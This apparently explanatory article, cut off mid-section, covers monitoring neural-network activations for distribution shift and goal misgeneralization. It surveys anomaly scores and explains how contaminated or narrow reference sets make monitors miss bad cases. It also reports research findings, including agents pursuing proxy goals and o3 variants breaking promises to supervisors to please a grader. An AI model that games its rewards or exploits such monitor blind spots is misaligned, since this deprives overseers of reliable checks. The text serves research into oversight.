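# Monitoring a neural network's intermediate layers for distribution shift that threatens intended behavior

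## What the monitor has to detect

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights fixed during training, and passes on the result. The vector of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is its activation for that input. These vectors can be long. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) worked with language models whose activations hold about 4,096 numbers in some cases. Any layer between the input and the output is an intermediate layer. Early layers are near the input, late layers are near the output, and the penultimate layer comes just before the one that produces the output.

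A neural network that behaves well on its training inputs may behave badly on others. One proposed safeguard is to monitor an intermediate layer. Developers record the layer's activations on a reference set of trusted inputs. For each new input, they compute an anomaly score, which rises as the layer's activations depart from those of the reference set, and they raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. This score measures how unusual an input is, but developers usually want to know whether the model will behave badly on it.

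### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Inputs from the same source as the training or reference data are in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD).

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the distribution of correct labels for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. Their example is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. For text, Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, describe a classifier of film reviews that receives book reviews. Words of praise such as "beautifully" carry over, but "book" replaces "movie".

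Semantic shift changes what the inputs contain or mean. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of an image classifier that is shown a bicycle, a category absent from its training. Arora and colleagues give an example in text, a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. Some definitions restrict semantic shift to new classes. Agents and chatbots do not sort their inputs into classes, so for them the term has to cover new situations, including new arrangements of familiar things.

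Covariate shift preserves the correct answer, but the network's own answer may still change, as it well might at night.

### Goal misgeneralization

Some failures under distribution shift look like breakdowns, while others look like competent work toward the wrong end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give the standard example of the second kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform video game in which a program generates new levels. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives numerical rewards for its actions and adjusts its behavior to collect more. The agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else.

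In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put it at a random accessible spot. The trained agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right. To test whether it had instead learned to head for the wall, the researchers built levels with a wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall in 114 episodes and kept running through it every time.

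Langosco and colleagues call the training reward, R, the intended objective. An agent misgeneralizes its goal when it earns little of R in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′, its behavioral objective. To define "capably", they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ, the sequence of situations and actions it went through. The first, p_agt(τ), is the path's probability if something pursuing a goal produced it, averaged over possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is the path's probability averaged over fixed rules of behavior that pursue no goal. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average.

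In a small grid world, the test worked as intended. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and about 0.07 to one that got stuck after its starting position changed. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice people mostly judge by watching what the agent does.

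*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both sorts of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in a certain order, and during training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a loss of competence. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully around the obstacles and collected negative reward, though doing nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1. The paper also adds to the definition of goal misgeneralization the condition that the model must have the capabilities that the *intended* goal requires in the new setting. Otherwise, it classifies the failure as one of competence.

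The two failures also respond differently as the agent improves. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned world model. Improving that model should make the agent blunder less. But if the agent has learned to value the wrong outcomes, the same improvement helps it plan more competently toward them.

### Distinguishing inputs

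Training did not correct the CoinRun agent because running right and going for the coin lead to the same place in the training levels, so the reward could not favor one over the other. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this using a true goal and a proxy goal, the learned substitute. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal (by more than a chosen margin C, in the general version). More loosely, a distinguishing input is one on which the two goals require different actions. A perfect score on levels with the coin at the end, however many are tested, is not evidence of which goal the agent learned. A level with the coin halfway along is distinguishing,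 and only an input of this kind can reveal that the agent has the wrong goal.

A few distinguishing levels in training may not be enough to rule out a policy that pursues the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can pass. With 1% of such levels, it loses at most 0.01 on average, which is within a tolerance of 0.02. This result shows only what can happen, and real training can do better. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the failure became much less common.

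Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related result for training that leaves two goals completely tied. If a training method might return any agent that is capable on the training data, it might return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, which depends on the goals networks learn most readily. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with particular goal objects, then tested them in mazes with two objects, often pairs for which training had not determined a preference. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score per object for each agent could predict, for about 90% of held-out pairs, which object the agent would reach more often.

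The same problem is harder to see in language models. A model that tries to please the program grading it and a model that does what its developers intend will act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this difference in versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had received no safety training. They trained copies on synthetic documents stating either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, or the reverse. The copies had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it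 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

### Unusual inputs and bad behavior

Most strange inputs are not distinguishing, and a distinguishing input can look ordinary. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes the same separation for image classifiers, between whether an input lies outside the training distribution and whether the model gets it wrong. The model can be right or wrong on inputs both inside and outside that distribution.

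| | Model behaves well | Model behaves badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual input** | An ordinary photo of a cat, classified as a cat | An ordinary photo of a frog, classified as a ship |
| **Unusual input** | A heavily brightened photo of a cat, still classified as a cat | A CoinRun level with the coin moved; the agent runs past it |

A detector of unusual inputs gives a false alarm on the brightened cat and misses the frog. Such mistakes are fairly common. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, using each image's source dataset, and measured the share of the classifier's errors it caught. When the OOD images showed classes absent from training, the median share across 18 experiments was below 93%. The share was even smaller for covariate shift and for images altered to fool the classifier.

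The line between usual and unusual inputs is also unclear. In the same study, a classifier scored 93.7% on the original photos, 80.4% after the first brightening step and 37.9% after the strongest. It is hard to say at which step the photos became OOD, but the errors can be counted. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of shift in models for tabular data, applies this reasoning to whole datasets. It labels a shift harmful only if accuracy falls by more than sampling noise would explain, about 4.8 percentage points with 1,280 examples. It counts an alarm on any milder shift as unnecessary.

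A layer monitor works only if dangerous inputs produce unusual activations at the layer it watches and most harmless inputs do not.

The assumption about dangerous inputs can fail because a network can discard the detail that matters. Langosco and colleagues studied the CoinRun agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward. They compared its estimates on 950 images with and without a visible coin, and the coin made no discernible difference. If a layer contains no information about the coin, no score computed from that layer can detect that the coin has moved. The CoinRun network probably retained some information about the coin, since the agent collected misplaced coins somewhat more often than an agent unable to see them would have. Still, the potential loss of this information makes the game a demanding test for activation monitors.

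A small change in the input can also cause a large change in behavior. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prepared a small language model to imitate two characters. One answers questions labelled "A" and refuses those labelled "B", and the other does the opposite. They then trained the model further with reinforcement learning on "A" questions alone. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on "A" questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on "B" questions. The questions were identical apart from the label, so a monitor would have only that short label to distinguish them by. The researchers built this flaw in on purpose, so the result is little evidence of how often such flaws arise naturally.

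Activations may also reveal when a network misreads an ordinary-looking input. In a two-dimensional projection of one classifier's activations, Guérin and colleagues found that correctly classified training images formed compact clusters, while misclassified ones often lay outside them. This finding does not support the assumption about harmless inputs, however. Darkness, blur and new vocabulary all change what a network receives, and people will soon ignore a monitor that raises an alarm at each of them.

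### Measuring a detector

Tests of detectors often report three numbers. Recall is the share of bad cases that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable inputs that do. Both depend on the alarm threshold. The third number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), is threshold-independent. It is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random acceptable input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

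Suppose four bad cases score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five acceptable inputs score 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1. A threshold of 5.5 flags three of the four bad cases (75% recall) and one of the five acceptable inputs (a 20% false positive rate). Lowering the threshold to 2.5 catches every bad case but raises the false positive rate to 60%. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one bad case and one acceptable input, in which the bad case scores higher. Here that is 15 of 20 pairs, or 0.75.

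Rates like these can make a detector look better than it is when bad inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is bad, the threshold of 5.5 produces about 266 false alarms for every true one.

A monitor's measured performance also depends on whether a positive example is a shifted input or an error by the network. Arora and colleagues tested a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews against Yelp reviews of businesses. A separate language model, used to detect improbable text, distinguished the Yelp reviews from the film reviews with an AUROC of 0.987. Yet the classifier was right on 94.4% of the Yelp reviews and 93.8% of the film reviews. On an equal mix of the two, a detector that flagged every Yelp review and nothing else would catch about 47% of the classifier's errors and flag about 50% of its correct answers, which is no better than flagging reviews at random. The language model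 scored text rather than activations, but the same arithmetic applies to any score of unusualness.

### Detectors with and without bad examples

An unsupervised anomaly detector learns only from the reference set, without examples of bad cases, and flags whatever departs from normal. A supervised probe is a small classifier trained on activations, using labelled examples of what it should detect, such as harmful requests.

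Where labelled examples exist, the probe tends to outperform Mahalanobis distance, an unsupervised score that measures distance from the reference mean, scaled by how much the reference data vary in each direction. Chen and colleagues compared how well the two separate safe from unsafe inputs across six language models. Their probe reached AUROCs between 0.972 and 0.993, while Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.756 to 0.914. On Meta's LLaMA3 8B, the probe scored 0.972 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.913.

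Labelled examples of bad behavior are never complete, because new attacks and new kinds of harm keep appearing. Chen and colleagues argue that a probe trained on older examples may generalize poorly to new ones. Goal misgeneralization is harder still, because a developer who could label examples of the failure would already have found inputs that distinguish the intended goal from the learned one, and could train on them. An unsupervised detector doesn't need examples of the failure in advance, but it has no information about which departures from normal are dangerous.

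## Computing an anomaly score from activations

Before an unsupervised detector can score a new input, its developers record activations on the reference set, reduce each input's activations to one vector, and fit a description of what is normal. Most of the scores below don't change the network's weights, so they also work on a model that someone else trained.

### Choosing the reference set

For an image classifier, the reference set is usually the training images or a sample of them. The reference set for a misbehavior monitor needs to be chosen more carefully, because the detector will accept any input that resembles it. Ideally, someone has checked that the model behaves as intended on every input in the set. For the CoinRun agent, the set would contain recordings of levels in which the agent reached the coin. If it also included recordings in which the agent ran past a misplaced coin,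 the detector would treat such scenes as normal.

The reference set must also cover the range of harmless inputs the model will receive in use. If it contains only English prompts, a harmless French prompt will probably look anomalous. Some scores need a class label for each reference input.

In a reference set, ten thousand frames from 20 game episodes contain far less information than ten thousand separate scenes, since neighboring frames are nearly identical. Developers should hold back part of the set when they fit the description of normal activations, because the description fits the inputs it came from a little too well and gives them lower scores than new but equally ordinary inputs. Further training changes the model's activations, so developers then have to record them again.

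### Reducing activations to one vector

A language model produces a vector at every layer for each token (a word or part of a word). At 4,096 numbers per token, a 500-token prompt yields about two million numbers at a single layer. The total grows with the length of the prompt, so developers reduce each prompt's activations to a vector of fixed length to compare prompts.

One option is to keep only the last token's vector, which is the only one that can reflect the whole prompt in a model that reads from left to right. Averaging over all tokens instead dilutes anything brief. For example, a strange ten-token phrase makes up only 2% of the average over 500 tokens. Taking the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens preserves a brief spike, but a single odd token can then dominate, and long prompts are more likely to contain one.

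Image networks have the same problem, because many of their layers produce a vector for each position in the image. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) averages these vectors over positions.

### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest useful description of normal consists of the mean of the reference vectors, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The score for a new vector z is

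MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Strictly, this is the square of the Mahalanobis distance. Researchers often skip the square root because it does not change the ranking of inputs.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) is 3/2 = 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is 1.5. The point (0, 1.5) is half as far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is 1.5/0.5 = 3. It is more anomalous because reference activations rarely fall that far from the mean along the second coordinate.

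Correlated coordinates must first be rotated onto the eigenvectors of Σ, the directions in which the reference data are uncorrelated. If λᵢ is the reference variance along direction i, and lᵢ is how far z lies from the mean in that direction, then MD(z) is the sum of lᵢ²/λᵢ over all directions. The directions that vary least in the reference set get the most weight.

A single mean describes a classifier's activations badly. If one class clusters around −10 and another around 10, the mean falls in the empty gap between them, and an activation there gets the lowest possible score. Lee and colleagues therefore gave each class k its own mean, μₖ, with one covariance matrix for all classes, computed from each input's deviation from its class mean:

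MDₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

The anomaly score is the smallest MDₖ(z), the distance to the nearest class.

This assumes that each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, all with the same shape. Lee and colleagues argued that this is plausible for the penultimate layer because, if it holds, the probability of each class given an activation has the same mathematical form as a standard classifier's output. A working classifier doesn't prove that the activations are Gaussian, but in Lee and colleagues' tests, choosing the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the classifier's own output.

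They also tested the score as a detector. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes, it separated those photos from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for a common baseline, the classifier's highest class probability. The score's AUROC rose to 0.991 when they combined several layers and slightly altered each input before scoring it.

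### Relative Mahalanobis distance

House numbers look very different from CIFAR-10 photos, but the Mahalanobis score does worse when new inputs resemble the reference set, as Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They trained a network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested it on CIFAR-10, which has similar photos of other classes. The new photos differed from the reference photos along the 120 directions in which the reference activations varied most. They looked similar along the other directions, which contributed so much to the sum that they hid the difference.

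Their remedy subtracts a background distance:

RMDₖ(z) = MDₖ(z) − MD₀(z)

Here MD₀ uses the mean and covariance of the whole reference set, ignoring classes, and the anomaly score is the smallest RMDₖ(z). A direction that does not help distinguish the classes has about the same mean and variance in both terms, so its contribution mostly cancels. Suppose input A is 50 from its nearest class and 48 from the background, while input B is 40 from its nearest class and 20 from the background. A has the higher plain score (50 versus 40), but B has the higher relative score (20 versus 2).

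On the CIFAR test, the change raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811. It helped more when a pretrained language model had to recognize user requests outside a fixed list of types, raising the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned that model on the task, the advantage disappeared: the plain score reached 0.979 and the relative score 0.976. They suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative variation.

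Agents and chatbots have no classes in this sense. Their developers can use MD₀ alone or define their own groups, such as types of task.

### When dimensions outnumber examples

A set of N reference vectors can vary in at most N − 1 directions. With 1,000 reference inputs and activations of 4,096 numbers, at least 3,097 directions have an estimated variance of zero, so the formula divides by zero. A few thousand more examples make the calculation possible but not reliable, because the smallest variances are still estimated much too low, and those directions have the most weight in the score.

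The usual remedy is regularization, which replaces Σ with a matrix such as (1 − α)Σ + αvI, where v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and α is between 0 and 1. This keeps every variance at or above αv. Without regularization, a shift of 0.1 along a direction with an estimated variance of 0.0001 adds 100 to the score. Adding 0.01 to that variance reduces the contribution to about 1.

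Developers can also ignore correlations and keep only each coordinate's variance, or pool the covariance across classes, as Lee and colleagues did. Pooling works less well if the classes' distributions differ in shape. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, 2026) proposes models for that case and for classes with few examples. These models generalize the relative score, and the paper finds that they can improve on existing methods.

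Another remedy is to use principal component analysis to keep only the directions of greatest variance. In the CIFAR experiment, those directions held the signal. But *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) reports that in at least one large image model, the best detection came mainly from the low-variance directions, which this method would discard.

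Reference data alone may not be enough to choose which directions to keep. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, computed principal components from reference and OOD activations together and kept the number of components that best detected each OOD dataset. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the components that worked best for one OOD dataset worked worse for others, and a developer who doesn't know what shift is coming cannot choose components this way.

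### Why the same score works on some models and fails on others

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared two strong image classifiers. One classified 87.1% of test images correctly and the other 84.5%, but the Mahalanobis detector missed 58.2% of OOD images with the more accurate model and 31.3% with the other. These miss rates, like those below, are the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold lets 95% of in-distribution images pass. (Papers in this field call them false positive rates, because they count an in-distribution image as a positive.)

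The cause was the length of the activation vectors. Lengths would vary little within a class if each class were a Gaussian cloud of the same shape, but in the more accurate model they varied widely, both within and between classes. Longer vectors got higher anomaly scores, so images that produced short vectors passed as normal regardless of their content. Black or single-color images often produce short vectors, which explains why Mahalanobis detectors can fail on these easy cases.

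Müller and Hein suggest dividing each vector by its length before fitting, so that only its direction remains. This consistently improved detection across 44 models.

In a 2026 ICML conference paper, Janiak and colleagues looked for a more general explanation. They fitted Mahalanobis detectors to 22 pretrained image models, with ImageNet (a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes) as the in-distribution data. Averaged over five OOD datasets, the plain score's miss rate ranged from 25.3% to 56.5%, depending on the model. The relative score narrowed the range to between 26.9% and 45.0%. It reduced the worst model's miss rate from 56.5% to 36.7%, but raised DINOv2's from 33.8% to 41.4%. Accuracy was again a poor guide to detection, since the detector missed fewer OOD images with a model that was 78.5% accurate than with one that was 83.5% accurate.

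Two properties of the in-distribution activations predicted much of this variation. The first, m, is the local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which activations spread out around a typical point. The researchers estimated it for each point from the distances r₁ to rₖ to its k nearest neighbors, with k = 50, and averaged over points:

LID = −1 / [the average of log(rⱼ/rₖ) over j = 1 to k]

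On a flat sheet, the number of neighbors within a given radius grows with the square of the radius. In ten dimensions, it grows with the tenth power. Most of the 50 neighbors then lie almost as far away as the farthest one, so the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is high.

The other property, |s|, measures how unevenly activations vary within classes. It is the steepness of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class variances, sorted from largest to smallest.

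Models with a lower product m|s| had lower miss rates. Janiak and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.85 in size.

A steep line plausibly hurts because the score divides by the variances. In the worked example, with variances 4 and 0.25, a deviation of length 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance if it lies along the higher-variance coordinate and 4 if it lies along the other. When the variances differ much more than that, the scores of ordinary inputs depend heavily on the direction of their deviation. These scores spread out and can overlap with those of unusual inputs. The role of m is less clear. The paper suggests that tight classes can make up for low dimensionality and vice versa, but that does not explain why a low product should be best.

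The researchers also generalized Müller and Hein's remedy by dividing z by a power of its length, ‖z‖^β. Setting β = 0 leaves activations unchanged, and β = 1 gives them all the same length. They chose β for each model using only m and |s|, without any OOD examples. Over 12 models, the average miss rate fell slightly, from 37.2% at β = 0 to 36.0% at β = 1 and 35.3% with the chosen β. On the two datasets that most resemble ImageNet, the detector with the chosen β still missed 57.8%.

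The study used only image models and took activations from their last layer. The product takes little compute to calculate on another network with labelled classes, but it may not predict detection in a language model or a game-playing agent.

### Nearest neighbors and local outlier factor

A nearest-neighbor score does without the Gaussian assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, divide each reference vector by its length and store it. For a new input, they do the same to its vector z, compute the distance to every stored vector and sort the results. The score is the distance to the k-th closest:

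rₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The method assumes only that unusual inputs lie far from the reference vectors. It needs no matrix inverse, but it has to store and search the whole reference set. It also gives every coordinate equal weight, so in the worked example, plain distance would rank (3, 0) as the more anomalous point. The choice of k matters, and Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 before settling on 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

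On a CIFAR-10 network, the nearest-neighbor detector missed 29.2% of OOD images on average, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance. It was also more consistent across five OOD datasets, with miss rates from 18.5% to 47.8%, while those for Mahalanobis distance ranged from 6.0% to 83.5%. The ranking was reversed on the 12 ImageNet models of the geometry study, where nearest neighbors missed 40.1% and plain Mahalanobis distance missed 37.2%.

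A nearest-neighbor distance that is normal in one region of activation space can be anomalous in another. Suppose that some reference activations form a tight cluster with neighbors about 0.1 apart, and others form a loose cluster with neighbors about 2 apart. A new point 1 away from the tight cluster is clearly anomalous, but a single threshold high enough to accept ordinary points in the loose cluster would miss it.

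The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing a point's surroundings with those of its neighbors. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the k nearest reference vectors to the new point p.
2. For each neighbor o, take the reachability distance, which is the larger of two numbers: the distance from p to o, and the distance from o to its own k-th neighbor.
3. Compute the local density of p, which is 1 divided by the average reachability distance. Do the same for each neighbor.
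4. Divide the neighbors' average density by the density of p.

A score near 1 means that the local density at p is about the same as at its neighbors. In the example, the new point has a density of about 1 and its neighbors have a density of about 10, so it scores about 10. The method assumes that an anomaly has a lower local density than its neighbors, so it can miss an unusual input in a region where reference activations are also sparse.

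### Deep SVDD

Deep support vector data description, or Deep SVDD, learns a new space in which normal data occupy a small ball. In a layer monitor, the monitored network stays fixed and a small additional network, φ, takes its activations as input. Training adjusts the weights of φ to bring the outputs for all n reference activations close to a center c:

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(zᵢ) − c‖² + a penalty on large weights

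The anomaly score of a new activation z is ‖φ(z) − c‖², the squared distance from φ(z) to the center c. As *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes, c is the mean of φ's outputs before training and stays fixed.

The formula allows a shortcut in which φ maps every input to c, making every distance zero and the detector useless. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) treats how to prevent this collapse as a recurring question for such methods. One common precaution is to build φ without constant (bias) terms, because those terms would let φ ignore its input.

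Even without a full collapse, the training objective favors a φ that discards features that vary among normal inputs, and one of those may be the feature needed to detect a dangerous input. Deep SVDD relies on dangerous inputs lacking the features that normal inputs share.

### Sparse-autoencoder similarity

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a method called SAID. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts an activation into a list of features, most of them zero, and is trained to rebuild the activation from that list. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something recognizable, such as a texture or a kind of animal.

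SAID works as follows:

1. Choose several layers of a trained classifier, and train an autoencoder on each layer's activations for the in-distribution images. Each autoencoder keeps the k largest features for an image and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt activation.
2. For every class and layer, store the average feature list of the training images in that class.
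3. For a new image, find the class that the classifier predicts.
4. At each layer, compute the cosine similarity between the image's feature list and the stored average for the predicted class.
5. Average the similarities over layers, and flag the image if the result is too low.

Cosine similarity depends on the relative sizes of the features, not their overall size. If the class average is (4, 3, 0), an image with features (8, 6, 0) has a similarity of 1, and one with (0, 3, 4) has 0.36. SAID therefore assumes that normal images of a class share a pattern of features. It compares each image with the average for the class the model predicted, so it may also flag some ordinary images that the model has misclassified, which a monitor for bad behavior should catch.

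For an ImageNet vision transformer, Karmacharya and colleagues used four layers and 2,048 features per layer, with 128 active at the two earlier layers and 384 at the two later ones. SAID stores only 4,000 averages for this model, whereas a nearest-neighbor detector must store a large set of reference vectors. But training an autoencoder for each layer takes considerable computing power.

On eight datasets with semantic shift, SAID reached an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven rival methods. Most of that lead came from images that look very different from ImageNet photos, such as textures, handwritten digits and clothing. On the two hardest datasets, SAID and relative Mahalanobis distance scored almost the same, with 0.726 each on one and 0.873 versus 0.872 on the other. On ResNet-50, an older kind of image network, SAID's average was only 0.003 above the best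 rival's. The tests covered only images, and a language model or an agent would need some substitute for the predicted class.

### Smoothness between layers

BLOOD (Between Layer Out-Of-Distribution detection) measures how a network transforms an input between layers, rather than where the input's activation lies. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) hypothesize in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* that training makes these transformations smooth for familiar inputs but leaves them rougher for unfamiliar ones. A transformation is smooth at a point if a tiny change in one layer's activation causes only a small change in the next layer's.

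The Jacobian matrix, J, holds the rates of change. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which number i in the next layer changes as number j in the current one changes. The score is the sum of the squared entries:

φ(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ²

If J's entries are 1, 2, 0 and 3, the score is 1 + 4 + 0 + 9 = 14. With 4,096 numbers in each layer, J has almost 17 million entries, so BLOOD estimates the sum of squares. It draws two random vectors, v and w, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes (wᵀJv)². On average, this equals the exact sum, and software can compute Jv without building the whole matrix. Jelenić and colleagues averaged 50 draws, using the activation of a special token that represents the whole text.

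BLOOD needs only the model's weights and no reference set, which makes it useful for a downloaded model whose training data are secret. However, its detection is weaker. The researchers tested text classifiers built on two language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with eight datasets each, and Mahalanobis distance fitted to the training data beat BLOOD in 15 of the 16 cases. BLOOD's performance also depended on how hard the original task was. When the researchers reduced a patent-sorting task to two classes, its AUROC with ELECTRA fell from 0.967 to 0.717. They think that an easier task requires less reshaping of the network, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ less in smoothness.

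BLOOD did outperform Mahalanobis distance when classifiers trained on film reviews received Yelp reviews. With ELECTRA, BLOOD scored 0.594 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.393, which is worse than chance. But Jelenić and colleagues note that their classifiers were more accurate on the Yelp reviews, so most of the extra detections would be false alarms, as in Arora and colleagues' test. When the new texts covered topics absent from training, Mahalanobis distance did better with RoBERTa, scoring 0.720 compared with 0.616 for BLOOD.

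### Contaminated and narrow reference sets

A reference set can contain bad cases that nobody noticed. They inflate the variance in the direction that distinguishes them from normal cases, which lowers the Mahalanobis distance of similar bad cases. In the worked example, suppose 5% of the reference activations are bad cases at (0, 3). The mean moves to (0, 0.15), and the variance of the second coordinate rises from 0.25 to about 0.67. A new bad case at (0, 3) then has a distance of 3.5 instead of 6. In the relative score, the contamination affects both terms, so its net effect is harder to predict.

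A nearest-neighbor score fails when enough bad cases lie close together. With k = 50, a new bad case near a cluster of 49 others still gets a high score, because its 50th neighbor is a distant normal input. If the cluster has 50, the 50th neighbor is also close, and the new case looks ordinary. The local outlier factor has the same weakness, because it compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbors, and in a large enough cluster those neighbors are also bad cases.

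Deep SVDD in its basic form pulls every reference example toward the center, the bad ones included. As *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) points out, this suits the assumption that all the training data belong to one class. A soft-boundary version tolerates some outliers by minimizing the radius R of the ball together with a penalty for points outside it:

minimize R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(zᵢ) − c‖² − R²) + a penalty on large weights

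According to *One-Class Classification* (2021), ν is an upper limit on the fraction of outliers. A developer therefore has to guess how contaminated the data are.

SAID's class averages should be more resistant to contamination. If bad cases share no features with normal ones, and all the feature lists are equally long, 5% contamination raises a new bad case's similarity to the average only from 0 to about 0.05. The autoencoder is more vulnerable because it also trains on the bad cases and may learn features that represent them well.

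A narrow reference set mostly causes false alarms. If the reference inputs are too alike, Mahalanobis distance exaggerates departures from them. In the worked example, reducing the second variance from 0.25 to 0.01 raises the distance of a harmless point at (0, 0.5) from 1 to 5. The local outlier factor similarly exaggerates departures from a set that is too tightly packed. With nearest neighbors and k = 50, a legitimate dialect that appears in only 30 reference prompts scores nearly as anomalous as one that is missing.

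A narrow set can also cause the two methods that train a new network to miss anomalies. Deep SVDD's extra network is trained only on the set, so it may happen to map a new kind of input close to the center. SAID's autoencoder always keeps k features active and may represent unfamiliar content with whichever familiar features fit best.

BLOOD avoids these problems when it computes a score, but the monitored model's training data effectively becomes the reference set. If that data contained bad cases, the network may transform them between layers as smoothly as it does other inputs. Developers still need trusted inputs to decide which scores should trigger an alarm.

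Reviewing the highest-scoring reference inputs by hand is an easy way to check for contamination. This finds isolated bad cases well but can miss a group large enough to have shifted the description of normal.

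## Choosing between early and late layers

A detector can use activations from any layer, and the same score can detect a shift at one layer and miss it at another.

### What early and late layers keep

In an image network, early layers respond mostly to edges, colors and textures, and later layers to object parts and whole objects. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) traced this progression in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, by pairing each layer's features with descriptive words. Words for colors and textures were most common between layers 2 and 5 of the 12, and words for objects and activities between layers 9 and 12.

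Late layers lose detail because training optimizes only the network's output. Training doesn't push a classifier to keep information about a photo's blur or lighting through to the last layer if that information doesn't help identify the object. In a fully trained classifier, the last-layer activations for each class tend to shrink toward a single point, an effect known as neural collapse. Uselis and Oh (2025) note in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* that this effect is weaker in intermediate layers.

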